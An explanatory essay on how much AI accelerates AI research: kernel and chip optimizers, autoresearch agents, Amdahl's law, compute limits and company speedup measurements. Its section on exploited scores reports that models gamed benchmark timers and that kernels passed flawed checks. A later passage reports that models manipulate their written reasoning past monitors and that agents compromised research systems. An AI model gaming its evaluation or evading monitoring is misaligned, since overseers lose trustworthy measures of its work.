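score = time taken by the standard version / time taken by the new kernel

with a score of zero for any kernel that fails to run or gives wrong answers. A kernel that takes 2 milliseconds where the standard version takes 5 therefore scores 2.5. The search resembles AlphaEvolve's, but the system also looks up documentation about the chip and studies measurements of where each kernel loses time. That lets general models such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 write code for MTIA, even though their training data contained nothing about it.

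The system solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test of kernel writing, and produced correct versions of 160 standard operations on three kinds of chip. In Meta's own applications, its kernels ran between 1.25 and 17 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a general-purpose library for building neural networks, and development took hours instead of weeks. These speedups were not measured against the best human work, and Meta describes the new kernels as competitive with those its experts write. If a kernel accounts for 5% of a system's running time, making it 17 times as fast reduces the total running time by only 4.7%.

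Sometimes the main benefit is having a kernel at all. If Meta's MTIA chip lacks a kernel for even one of the small operations that prepare a model's input, Meta may have to run that preparation on separate machines. In one case, this raised the delay on the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Writing the missing kernels makes a new chip usable sooner, which could matter more to AI progress than making old chips slightly faster. AI companies that want to use several kinds of chip at once also have to deal with missing kernels.

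### Designing chips

Narrow optimizers have better scores to work with for small hardware parts than for large ones. A program can check whether a revised circuit still does the same calculation and estimate how much area and power it uses. The layout of a whole chip is harder to score, because the best way to judge it is to route every wire, which takes much longer than a rough estimate.

Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to place a chip's large blocks on a grid one at a time, with a reward based on quick estimates of wire length and congestion. In *Nature* in 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Google has used the system on several generations of TPUs. In 2023, a team at the University of California San Diego that included Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng tried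 to reproduce the method and found that simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, and commercial design software often did better.

Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team hadn't first trained AlphaChip on other chips, as the original method required, and had used much less computing power. Outsiders can't settle the dispute by testing AlphaChip on TPU designs, because Google keeps them secret. The dispute matters less for whether narrow tools can do this work, because AlphaChip and simulated annealing are both narrow optimizers that search for a layout that does well on a fixed score.

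*CoEvoP&R* (2026) uses language models to evolve the formulas that guide chip layout, and compares three ways of allocating compute. Combining quick estimates with full routing for selected candidates gave better layouts than relying only on quick estimates or routing every candidate. Routing every candidate presumably did worse because each test takes so much compute that the search can make too few attempts. A search can therefore use a quick score that isn't completely accurate, as long as it is good enough to decide which candidates to test in full.

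### Tuning, or research?

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left the autoresearch agent running for two days. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved the training of a small language model. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, the 20 changes cut training time by 11%. The agent may edit only one file, each experiment has a fixed time limit, and each change is judged by a single number.

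Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, which had for years used automated experiments to choose architectures and settings. Karpathy answered that earlier architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code it liked, learn from its experiments and look things up on the internet. The agent's job is as narrow as any in AutoML, but the agent can make changes that nobody listed in advance.

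Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the difference directly in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training on one chip for the autoresearch task, and repeated each run three times. Most methods could change only 14 settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, while one agent could rewrite the training code. The score measures prediction error, so lower is better, and every method started from about 0.991.

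| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a mid-sized open model | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with a mid-sized open model | Training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical tuning algorithm | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

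When the agent could change only the 14 settings, it did worse than random search. It stayed close to its first few ideas, whereas TPE uses a statistical model of which settings have worked and which have failed. The agent did considerably better when it could edit the code, especially with a stronger model. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that it still fell short of TPE, but the difference of 0.0002 is far smaller than the variation between runs, so the result is best read as a tie.

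The best method, Centaur, combines a classical algorithm with a language model. The algorithm, CMA-ES, tracks which settings work well together. In 30% of the trials, the language model is given this information and can replace the algorithm's suggestion with its own. Centaur did slightly better than TPE even with a very small language model. A tool with no general ability can therefore match a frontier model on a fixed list of settings, and some general knowledge improves it further. A general model becomes essential when the search has to go beyond the list.

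*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) argues that agents do go beyond tuning. Two agents ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days to build a system that recognises collisions in dashcam videos. Li found that the choice of architecture explained 94% of the differences in performance, and settings within an architecture only 6%. But the agents chose from options that people had supplied, which were six pre-trained vision models, five ways of combining video frames over time and four ways of summarising the result. Some of the vision models were much worse for the task than others, so the choice of architecture would have mattered a great deal however it was made. It is more informative to compare the agents with random choices from the same options. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 out of 1, against 0.965 for random choices.

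Letting the model plan the whole search isn't always best. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) found that a language model rewriting a network's description improved the network at first but quickly stalled. A method that limited the model to particular kinds of change, and used statistics to guide the choice among them, improved the network more slowly but ended up with a better one. The model seems to have stalled because it kept returning to familiar designs.

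Evolutionary code search has a similar tendency. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 searches on mathematical and programming problems and sorted the edits into nine types. The most common type was adjusting numerical settings, but each structural change or efficiency improvement was more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

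Stronger models rely less on tuning settings. In the CIFAR speedrun, an image-classifier contest, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule and adjusted settings. Claude Fable 5 instead started with smaller images and increased their size during training. This was more than tuning, since no list of 14 settings would have included it. The technique was already well known from larger image contests, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR records.

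It is less certain how much of this would help frontier models. Karpathy's 11% gain held on a larger model, but both models were small. Some settings do carry over well with the right scaling rules. In 2022, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI showed that under such rules the best learning rate stays almost the same as a network grows, and they used settings from a 40-million-parameter model to train one with 6.7 billion parameters. There is no comparable rule for architectures. Karpathy proposes testing ideas on small models and promoting the best to larger and larger ones, as companies already do. Each promotion takes more compute than the last, so the search can tolerate far more mistakes about small models than about large ones.

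### How much of AI research has a good score

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tried to define the kind of work at which AI now excels. He described software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that public models could succeed about half the time on such tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. That is roughly 20 times as long as the tasks they could manage in METR's standard test.

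When results are easy to check, companies can use the checks to train models, and the models can use them again while they work. An agent that writes a good set of tests can spend weeks correcting its own mistakes, so bad decisions slow it down without ruining the project. In Greenblatt's trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects. On an AI research task that people had already optimized well, it made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. It was poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of its effort on small adjustments.

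Greenblatt judges that "not that much of currently done AI R&D" clearly belongs to this class. The class includes writing fast versions of precisely specified experiments, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a good, cheap benchmark. It excludes optimizing many parts of a full-scale training run, because only an expensive run can show whether a change is harmless. Greenblatt therefore expects great skill at easily checked tasks to speed up research moderately before something else limits it.

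These are one researcher's impressions, based on models that companies have since surpassed. But better models don't automatically make a training run cheaper to check, so the boundary may still hold after the estimates of what AI can do inside it are out of date. Greenblatt also doubts that the boundary is fixed. If AI could do easily checked work at almost no cost, companies might find ways to make most of their progress through small, cheap experiments, even if they make little that way today.

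Applying the same test to each source of progress gives a rough picture of how far narrow optimizers can reach.

| Source of progress | Is there a cheap, fast score? | Can people trust it for large models? | What optimizers have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Yes for circuits; only rough estimates for whole layouts | Depends on how well the estimates predict the finished chip | Improved circuits and layouts for TPUs |
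| Systems software | Yes, often within seconds | Usually, if the tests use real chips and realistic inputs | Sped up kernels, scheduling and storage |
| Hyperparameters | Yes on small models | Often, with suitable scaling rules | Matched or beaten manual tuning |
| Architectures | Yes on small models | Sometimes; gains can vanish with size | Found better combinations of known parts |
| Data | Only by training a model on it | Uncertain | Few public results |
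| Post-training | Yes for single skills; no for overall quality | Uncertain, since one gain can hide losses elsewhere | Improved prompts and single skills |
| New paradigms | Rarely, until someone has had the idea | Unknown in advance | No clear case |

Training data is difficult to optimize because a document has no score of its own, so researchers judge it by its effect on a trained model. Small models are an unreliable guide to how data will affect large ones. A large model may learn from difficult or unusual text that a small one cannot use, so a filter that helps the small model could remove material that the large one needs. Narrower jobs, such as finding duplicates faster, have much better measures of success. Google DeepMind's 2026 account lists generating synthetic data among AlphaEvolve's uses but gives no figures for it. Greenblatt is unsure whether work on data belongs in the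 easily checked class.

Many post-training benchmarks are quick to run, which makes post-training look easier, but their results can mislead. Gideoni and colleagues used competition mathematics problems to compare methods that search for scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers. Each search tested its candidates only a few times and picked the highest scorer, so it largely selected for luck. On new problems, every chosen scaffold did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

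Reinforcement learning also requires developers to build the tasks on which a model trains. An optimizer could produce thousands of them, but it is hard to check whether a task rewards the right behaviour. Greenblatt says it is unclear how much harm it would do if a substantial share of the tasks were badly flawed. If flawed tasks do little harm, companies could automate a large part of post-training with the tools they have.

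New paradigms seem furthest out of reach for narrow optimizers, but only partly because they lack a score to optimize. When Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, they tested it on standard translation benchmarks, and the larger version trained in three and a half days on eight chips. An evaluator for translation quality could have identified the Transformer as an improvement. But no optimizer of the time could have proposed it, because architecture searches then worked from fixed sets of components. Code search with a general model isn't limited to such a set, so it could in principle produce a comparable design.

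Other new paradigms change the score being optimized. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use far more computation per answer than earlier models did. A search for the best answer with a fixed amount of computation would have rejected them early on. Someone first had to decide that better answers were worth the extra computation, and an optimizer with a fixed score can't make that decision.

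### When a search exploits its score

An optimizer can raise its score by exploiting flaws in the evaluator as well as by making real improvements. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved kernels for Nvidia chips, and reported that many of them ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels weren't faster. A weakness in the evaluation code had let a kernel pass the correctness check without doing the whole calculation. Sakana acknowledged the error and began strengthening its tests. Kernels have some of the most reliable scores in AI research, so less reliable scores are likely to have problems at least as serious.

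A search can also raise its score without making a real improvement, even when it does nothing that looks like cheating. If an agent tries 700 changes that make no real difference, random measurement error will typically make the best one look like an improvement of about three times the usual error. Retesting the winners, or trying them on a different model as Karpathy did, catches most such mistakes. Searches can also overfit by adapting to the particular examples in the test. Pelleriti and colleagues used hidden tests to rescore the winning programs that four search systems had produced for programming contest problems, and found that two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system's program gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests, while another's lost about as many despite a better public score.

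The CIFAR speedrun included more deliberate cases. Claude Fable 5 moved some of the preparation outside the timed part of the run. It also resubmitted its programs, hoping to get a faster machine, and in one run it added a pause to let the chip cool before the clock started. Fable 5 improved on the record by 22% according to the contest's timer, and by 7.6% after the testers removed everything that wasn't a real improvement in training. The agent often turned to these tricks after it had said it was finished and an automatic message had told it to keep improving.

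Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also tried to influence what the timer measured, but less persistently and less ingeniously. If this pattern holds, an evaluator that works well with one generation of models may fail with the next, and people will have to keep repairing the scores that narrow optimizers depend on. Repairing the speedrun score meant reviewing Fable 5's solution change by change and running the legitimate version 200 times to measure its actual speed.

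## How far human work and computing power limit the speed-up

People still have to review an optimizer's results and fix the score it optimizes, and a faster search doesn't speed up that work. Similarly, AI makes some parts of AI R&D many times faster, some slightly faster and some no faster. The overall gain depends heavily on what stays slow, such as work that only people can do, experiments that need scarce chips, and steps that can't begin until others have finished.

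### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law turns this into a formula. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest as it was. The whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new total time as a share of the old. It adds the time for the unaccelerated work, 1 − p, to the time for the accelerated work, which has shrunk from p to p/s.

The formula can also be used to find *p* when the overall time saving is known. The AlphaEvolve kernel ran 1.23 times as fast as before and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Setting (1 − p) + p/1.23 equal to 0.99 gives a *p* of 0.053, so the kernel originally took up about 5% of the training time.

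If AI did 80% of research work instantly, the other 20% would still take people as long as before, so research would go at most 5 times as fast. At 95%, the limit would be 20 times. The table gives the overall speedup for several combinations.

| Share of the work that AI accelerates | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
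| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

AI that does half the work of research instantly only doubles the pace, while AI that makes 95% of it ten times faster raises the pace almost sevenfold. This favours general agents. A narrow optimizer may cut the time for one job to almost nothing, but few jobs take up much of the total time. To get the larger speed-up from narrow tools, a company would need them for nearly all its work, including many small jobs for which nobody has thought to build a tool.

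### Newman's objection to AI 2027

AI 2027 forecasts that research will eventually go 25, then 250, then 2,000 times as fast as it would without AI. Newman objects in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speedups require AI to accelerate almost every detail of R&D. For a 25-fold speedup, the work that stays at its old pace can make up at most 4% of the original total. For a 2,000-fold speedup, the limit is 0.05%, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year.

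Newman points out that AI R&D involves much more than designing, running and analysing experiments. People also clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and try out new models informally. There may be more kinds of work as models enter fields like law or business planning, because each field may need its own experts to produce data and judge answers. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others, and Newman doubts that companies could always work around the harder ones.

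The forecast already contained a reply, which is that Amdahl's law limits how fast a company gets through its existing work, but not how much it gains by replacing that work with something more valuable. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time, and an AI chooses experiments far better than people do but can't run them any faster. Doing the other half of the work instantly would only double the pace. But if researchers learned three times as much from each of the better experiments, progress would triple even if none of them finished sooner. Newman answers that research has too many different parts for a gain in one to make up for delays in all the others. He also expects AI to become good at running experiments before it becomes good at choosing them.

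In the discussion that followed, one of the forecasters explained that the "superhuman AI researcher" is supposed to do everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to improve AI's research abilities. On that definition, no human work remains to slow it down. Newman conceded that the argument from Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. But if a milestone requires AI to do everything, one activity that is hard to automate could delay it for years, and Amdahl's law applies in the meantime.

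Until then, people can move from the tasks AI has taken over to those it hasn't. This produces the one-time gain that Eth and Davidson describe. Moving people this way would let a company reach the limit in Amdahl's law but wouldn't raise it. The gain is smaller if people aren't good at the remaining work or can't find enough of it to do.

People also choose different work when AI makes it faster. In April 2026, Anthropic used Claude to make over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but the company gives it as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. METR therefore distinguishes between AI's uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work. Suppose that a program for displaying results would take 20 hours to write without AI and would save 2 hours. Nobody would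 write it until AI cut the writing time to one hour. AI would then make someone 20 times as fast on the new task, but the net benefit would be one hour.

Newman proposes watching whether AI helps with a widening range of research tasks or gives very large speedups on only a few. OpenAI reports that its researchers used coding agents more in all six of Epoch's categories of work in August 2026 than in January, which suggests the range is widening. But high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents produced, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

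Checking AI's work is one of the tasks still left to people. At Anthropic, where human code review had become a bottleneck, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change. It helps, but a retrospective test found that it would have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Companies check for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Newer models can manipulate that text, and they sometimes complete complex tasks without producing any. How much this slows research depends on how much risk a company will accept. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research systems, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest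 models for two weeks.

### Replacing computing power with labour

Even if AI did all the labour, experiments would still need chips. Labour and compute can replace each other to some extent. A team can save compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run, or save labour by testing ideas instead of arguing about them. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises the cost of its research will use about ε% more compute per unit of labour.

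The two inputs are good substitutes when ε is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other when ε is below 1. At zero, they are like taxis and drivers, where hiring a second driver for a taxi already on the road gets no more passengers home.

A standard formula for combining the two is

research effort = [a · C^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/ε

*C* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is the total labour of people and AI, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much compute matters. If *C* and *L* both equal 1 today, so does research effort. When ε is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows. With unlimited researchers, research effort approaches

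a^(1/ρ) · C

and only more compute can raise it further. If *a* and ε are both 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is twice today's effort. The next table gives research effort with the same chips and a growing workforce, when *a* is 0.5.

| Elasticity ε | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
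| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with compute in place of the work that AI doesn't accelerate. Nobody knows the elasticity well, and the table shows that an unlimited workforce of AI researchers would double research effort if it is 0.5 but multiply it by 16 if it is 0.8.

The elasticity, ε, also helps determine whether automated research would produce explosive growth. If ε is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, research effort eventually stops growing no matter how much the software improves. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, but in that case a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which seems implausible. If ε is above 1, the outcome depends on the returns to research, *r*, as it does in Eth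 and Davidson's equation.

Data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 give two conflicting estimates of ε. Compute became much cheaper in those years, while researchers' wages changed little. If compute and labour were complements, the companies should have spent a growing share of their research budgets on people, because cheap compute would have left labour as the bottleneck. They didn't, which gives the first estimate, 2.58. At that value, enough automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

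The second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models. Such experiments have become more expensive, because frontier models have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. The companies responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on compute, as they would if the experiments were essential. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

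The data behind both estimates are weak. They cover only four companies, many of the salaries come from job postings and similar sources, and the headcounts include people who do no research. The companies don't regularly publish how much compute they use for research, so the calculation assumes a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute, taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company can run is constant, so the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The second estimate still seems closer to how companies work, since gains on small models may disappear at full size.

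Better algorithms wouldn't necessarily remove the limit that computing power sets on experiments. They reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, but if companies use the savings to train better models, they can run no more full-size experiments than before. Small experiments help if their results carry over to full-size models. A company that could trust tests using a thousandth of the compute could run a thousand times as many, but only gain this once. To keep raising the limit, AI would have to get steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

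If compute is the main limit, narrow optimizers have an advantage that can't be seen from their share of working hours. Suppose ε and *a* are both 0.5 and a company already has a thousand times today's research labour. Doubling the number of AI researchers would raise research effort by about 0.05%. A kernel optimizer that freed up 1% more compute would raise it by about 1%, twenty times as much.

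An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted experiments on its Astra model to more secure environments because the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, which suggests that they had more uses for chips than the supply allowed. This doesn't establish how well extra labour could substitute for chips.

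### Limits to working in parallel

Research can be slow even when labour and chips are plentiful. If two teams discover the same algorithm, they contribute no more than one team would. Extra researchers therefore help only as far as a company can divide research into different useful tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the usual growth models leave out this limit. In those models, each extra researcher adds less than the last, but enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast.

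Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the factory would let them test more ideas at once, but someone would have to build it first.

Some steps in AI research must also happen in order. Each update to a model during training starts from the result of the previous one, so extra chips can shorten a run only up to a point. If a project requires a series of three-month training runs, each designed using the results of the last, it can complete at most four a year, however many researchers work on it. Faster chips or more efficient training could shorten the runs.

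The other difficulty is coordination. A million AI researchers would need a million useful tasks and would have to learn from one another's results. In some ways they would be easier to organise than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. But copies also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, although today's are much less varied.

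Trammell adds "parallelization technology" to the growth model, meaning whatever helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example. The amount of research a company can put to use is then

effective research input = min(R, P)

where *R* is the amount of research labour and compute available, and *P* is the most that current technology can use at once. Suppose the two start out equal, with *R* doubling every two months and *P* every four. After a year, *R* has grown 64-fold, but effective input has grown only 8-fold.

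If *P* keeps up with *R*, the standard predictions still hold. If it grows more slowly than *R* but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but takes longer. If *P* grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks that automation will probably still produce an explosion, but that past data on algorithms and research effort aren't enough to predict whether or when it will happen.

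Very few researchers have tried to measure *P*. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training nanoGPT faster, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would have to distinguish the effect of duplicated work from the one Cunningham and Shetty describe, in which agents run out of easy improvements.

Narrow optimizers also have to wait for results, because each round of an evolutionary search builds on the scores from earlier rounds. A kernel search can complete many rounds in a day, but a project that needs full-size training runs may take months to produce each result.

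### Measured speedups in companies and trials

The amount of code people produce has changed the most. The code each Anthropic engineer merges per day stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024 and has since risen eightfold. The rise started in 2025, when Claude began running code as well as suggesting it, and steepened in 2026 as Claude began working alone for longer. The timing makes AI the likely cause, but the measure counts lines of code, and AI can write many lines that add little.

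By OpenAI's measurements, its researchers' agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. The ratio had stayed below one until June. Kahn describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the figure measures running time, and an agent can run for hours without achieving much. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using over $600 of computation a day on agents, and the top tenth each used over $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' bills had reached $23,000 a day by November.

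OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Its supply of chips had grown significantly over the same period, so agents may not be the only cause of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

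Surveys rely on people's own estimates of the gain. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. In a broader METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave reasons to doubt even gains of that size. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

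Controlled trials have so far found smaller gains than surveys. From February to June 2025, METR gave experienced open-source developers tasks with and without AI tools and found that AI made them 20% slower. A second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, found that AI cut working time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider these results unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured gain too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

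METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first of these problems by letting everyone use AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them all to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

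Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between years. But the experiment compared two models, so the gain over working without AI would also depend on how much Opus 4.6 helped. The task had a clear score that took few resources to obtain, and the result may not carry over to work without one. The time saved includes only people's active time, so it doesn't show how much sooner the work was finished or how much computation the agents used.

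Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's company-wide assessment of Anthropic's progress took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR employees. The team interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free computation.

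The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one measure of ability. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

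According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. If so, and if the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work could be slower.

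METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the view that compute or human work has already capped the gains. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

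Anthropic's own estimate was similar, but its public statement made it sound lower. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

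In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its AI progress. In late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than an AI system building a successor by itself.

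### Why these figures can all be true

The figures sound contradictory mainly because they count different things.

| Result | What it compares | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Anthropic's engineers in 2026 and in 2024 | Lines of code merged |
| 4 times | Anthropic's research staff with and without AI | Their own estimates of output |
| 3.1 to 1 | Agents and people at OpenAI | Hours of running time and hours of labour |
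| 1.8 times | People using Fable 5 and people using Opus 4.6 | Human hours needed for one fixed-score task |
| 1.9 times | Anthropic's pace since October 2025 and before it | Benchmark scores |
| No significant speedup | Google DeepMind's recent and earlier pace | AI progress, by the company's own account |

A large gain in one research activity can produce a much smaller gain in overall progress, because other human work and the supply of computing power also limit progress. Suppose that writing code took 40% of researchers' time and AI made it eight times as fast. By Amdahl's law, researchers would get through their work about 1.5 times as fast. If the supply of chips stayed the same and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5, with equal weights, research effort would rise by a factor of only 1.2. Under the same assumptions, a fourfold rise in the output of labour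 would increase research effort by a factor of 1.6. These values are illustrative, and Anthropic's supply of chips hasn't been constant, but they show how staff could be right about a fourfold gain while the company as a whole moved less than twice as fast.

Google DeepMind's two statements could also both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, and an unchanged pace could mean that AI is offsetting the slowdown. AI would then be a major factor in the company's gains without causing any acceleration. But the statements may instead reflect faster progress between October and November, or a looser use of "recursive self-improvement" in an interview. To distinguish between these explanations, the company would have to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI's help, and METR has found that many developers no longer want to work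 without AI.

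## Whether choosing experiments requires a general AI researcher

If chips limit how many experiments a company can run, its progress depends heavily on running the right ones. AI 2027 forecast that a superhuman coder would speed research up fivefold and that a complete AI researcher, which would also choose the experiments, would speed it up 25-fold. Anthropic thinks progress would compound even if AI never learned to choose well, but better choices would still add a great deal. Whether making those choices requires a general researcher depends on what research taste consists of. It covers at least four kinds of decision, and feedback arrives much faster for some than for others.

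| Decision | Example | When people learn whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Whether to work on models that keep learning after their release | Often years later, and only if somebody pursues the question |
| Choosing the next experiment | Whether to change the learning rate or the mix of data next | Within hours or days on a small model |
| Predicting what will carry over to larger scale | Whether a gain on a small model justifies a large training run | After the large run, weeks or months later |
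| Knowing when to stop | Whether three failed runs mean that an idea is wrong | Often never, unless someone else keeps trying |

Choosing the next experiment is the easiest of these to practise. Learning when to abandon an idea is harder, because a researcher who abandons a good one usually never finds out it was good.

### What a predictor can learn from past results

Narrow tools have the longest record in predicting the effect of scale. Developers train a series of small models, plot their error against the computation used, fit a curve called a scaling law, and extend it to the size they want. This prediction requires only a formula and some data points, not general ability. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with about a ten-thousandth of the computation.

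Scaling laws can also correct a choice that a single small test would get wrong. Suppose recipe A has 5% less error than recipe B on a small model, counting only the error that more training could remove. Each tenfold increase in computation then cuts A's error by 10% and B's by 12%. The two curves cross after about 2.3 tenfold increases, so B is better for a model trained with a thousand times the computation. Developers who tested both recipes only at one small size would pick A, but they could see B's error falling faster if they tested at several sizes. However, developers can't fit a curve to an idea that nobody has tried at any size, and the curves predict a model's error better than its usefulness.

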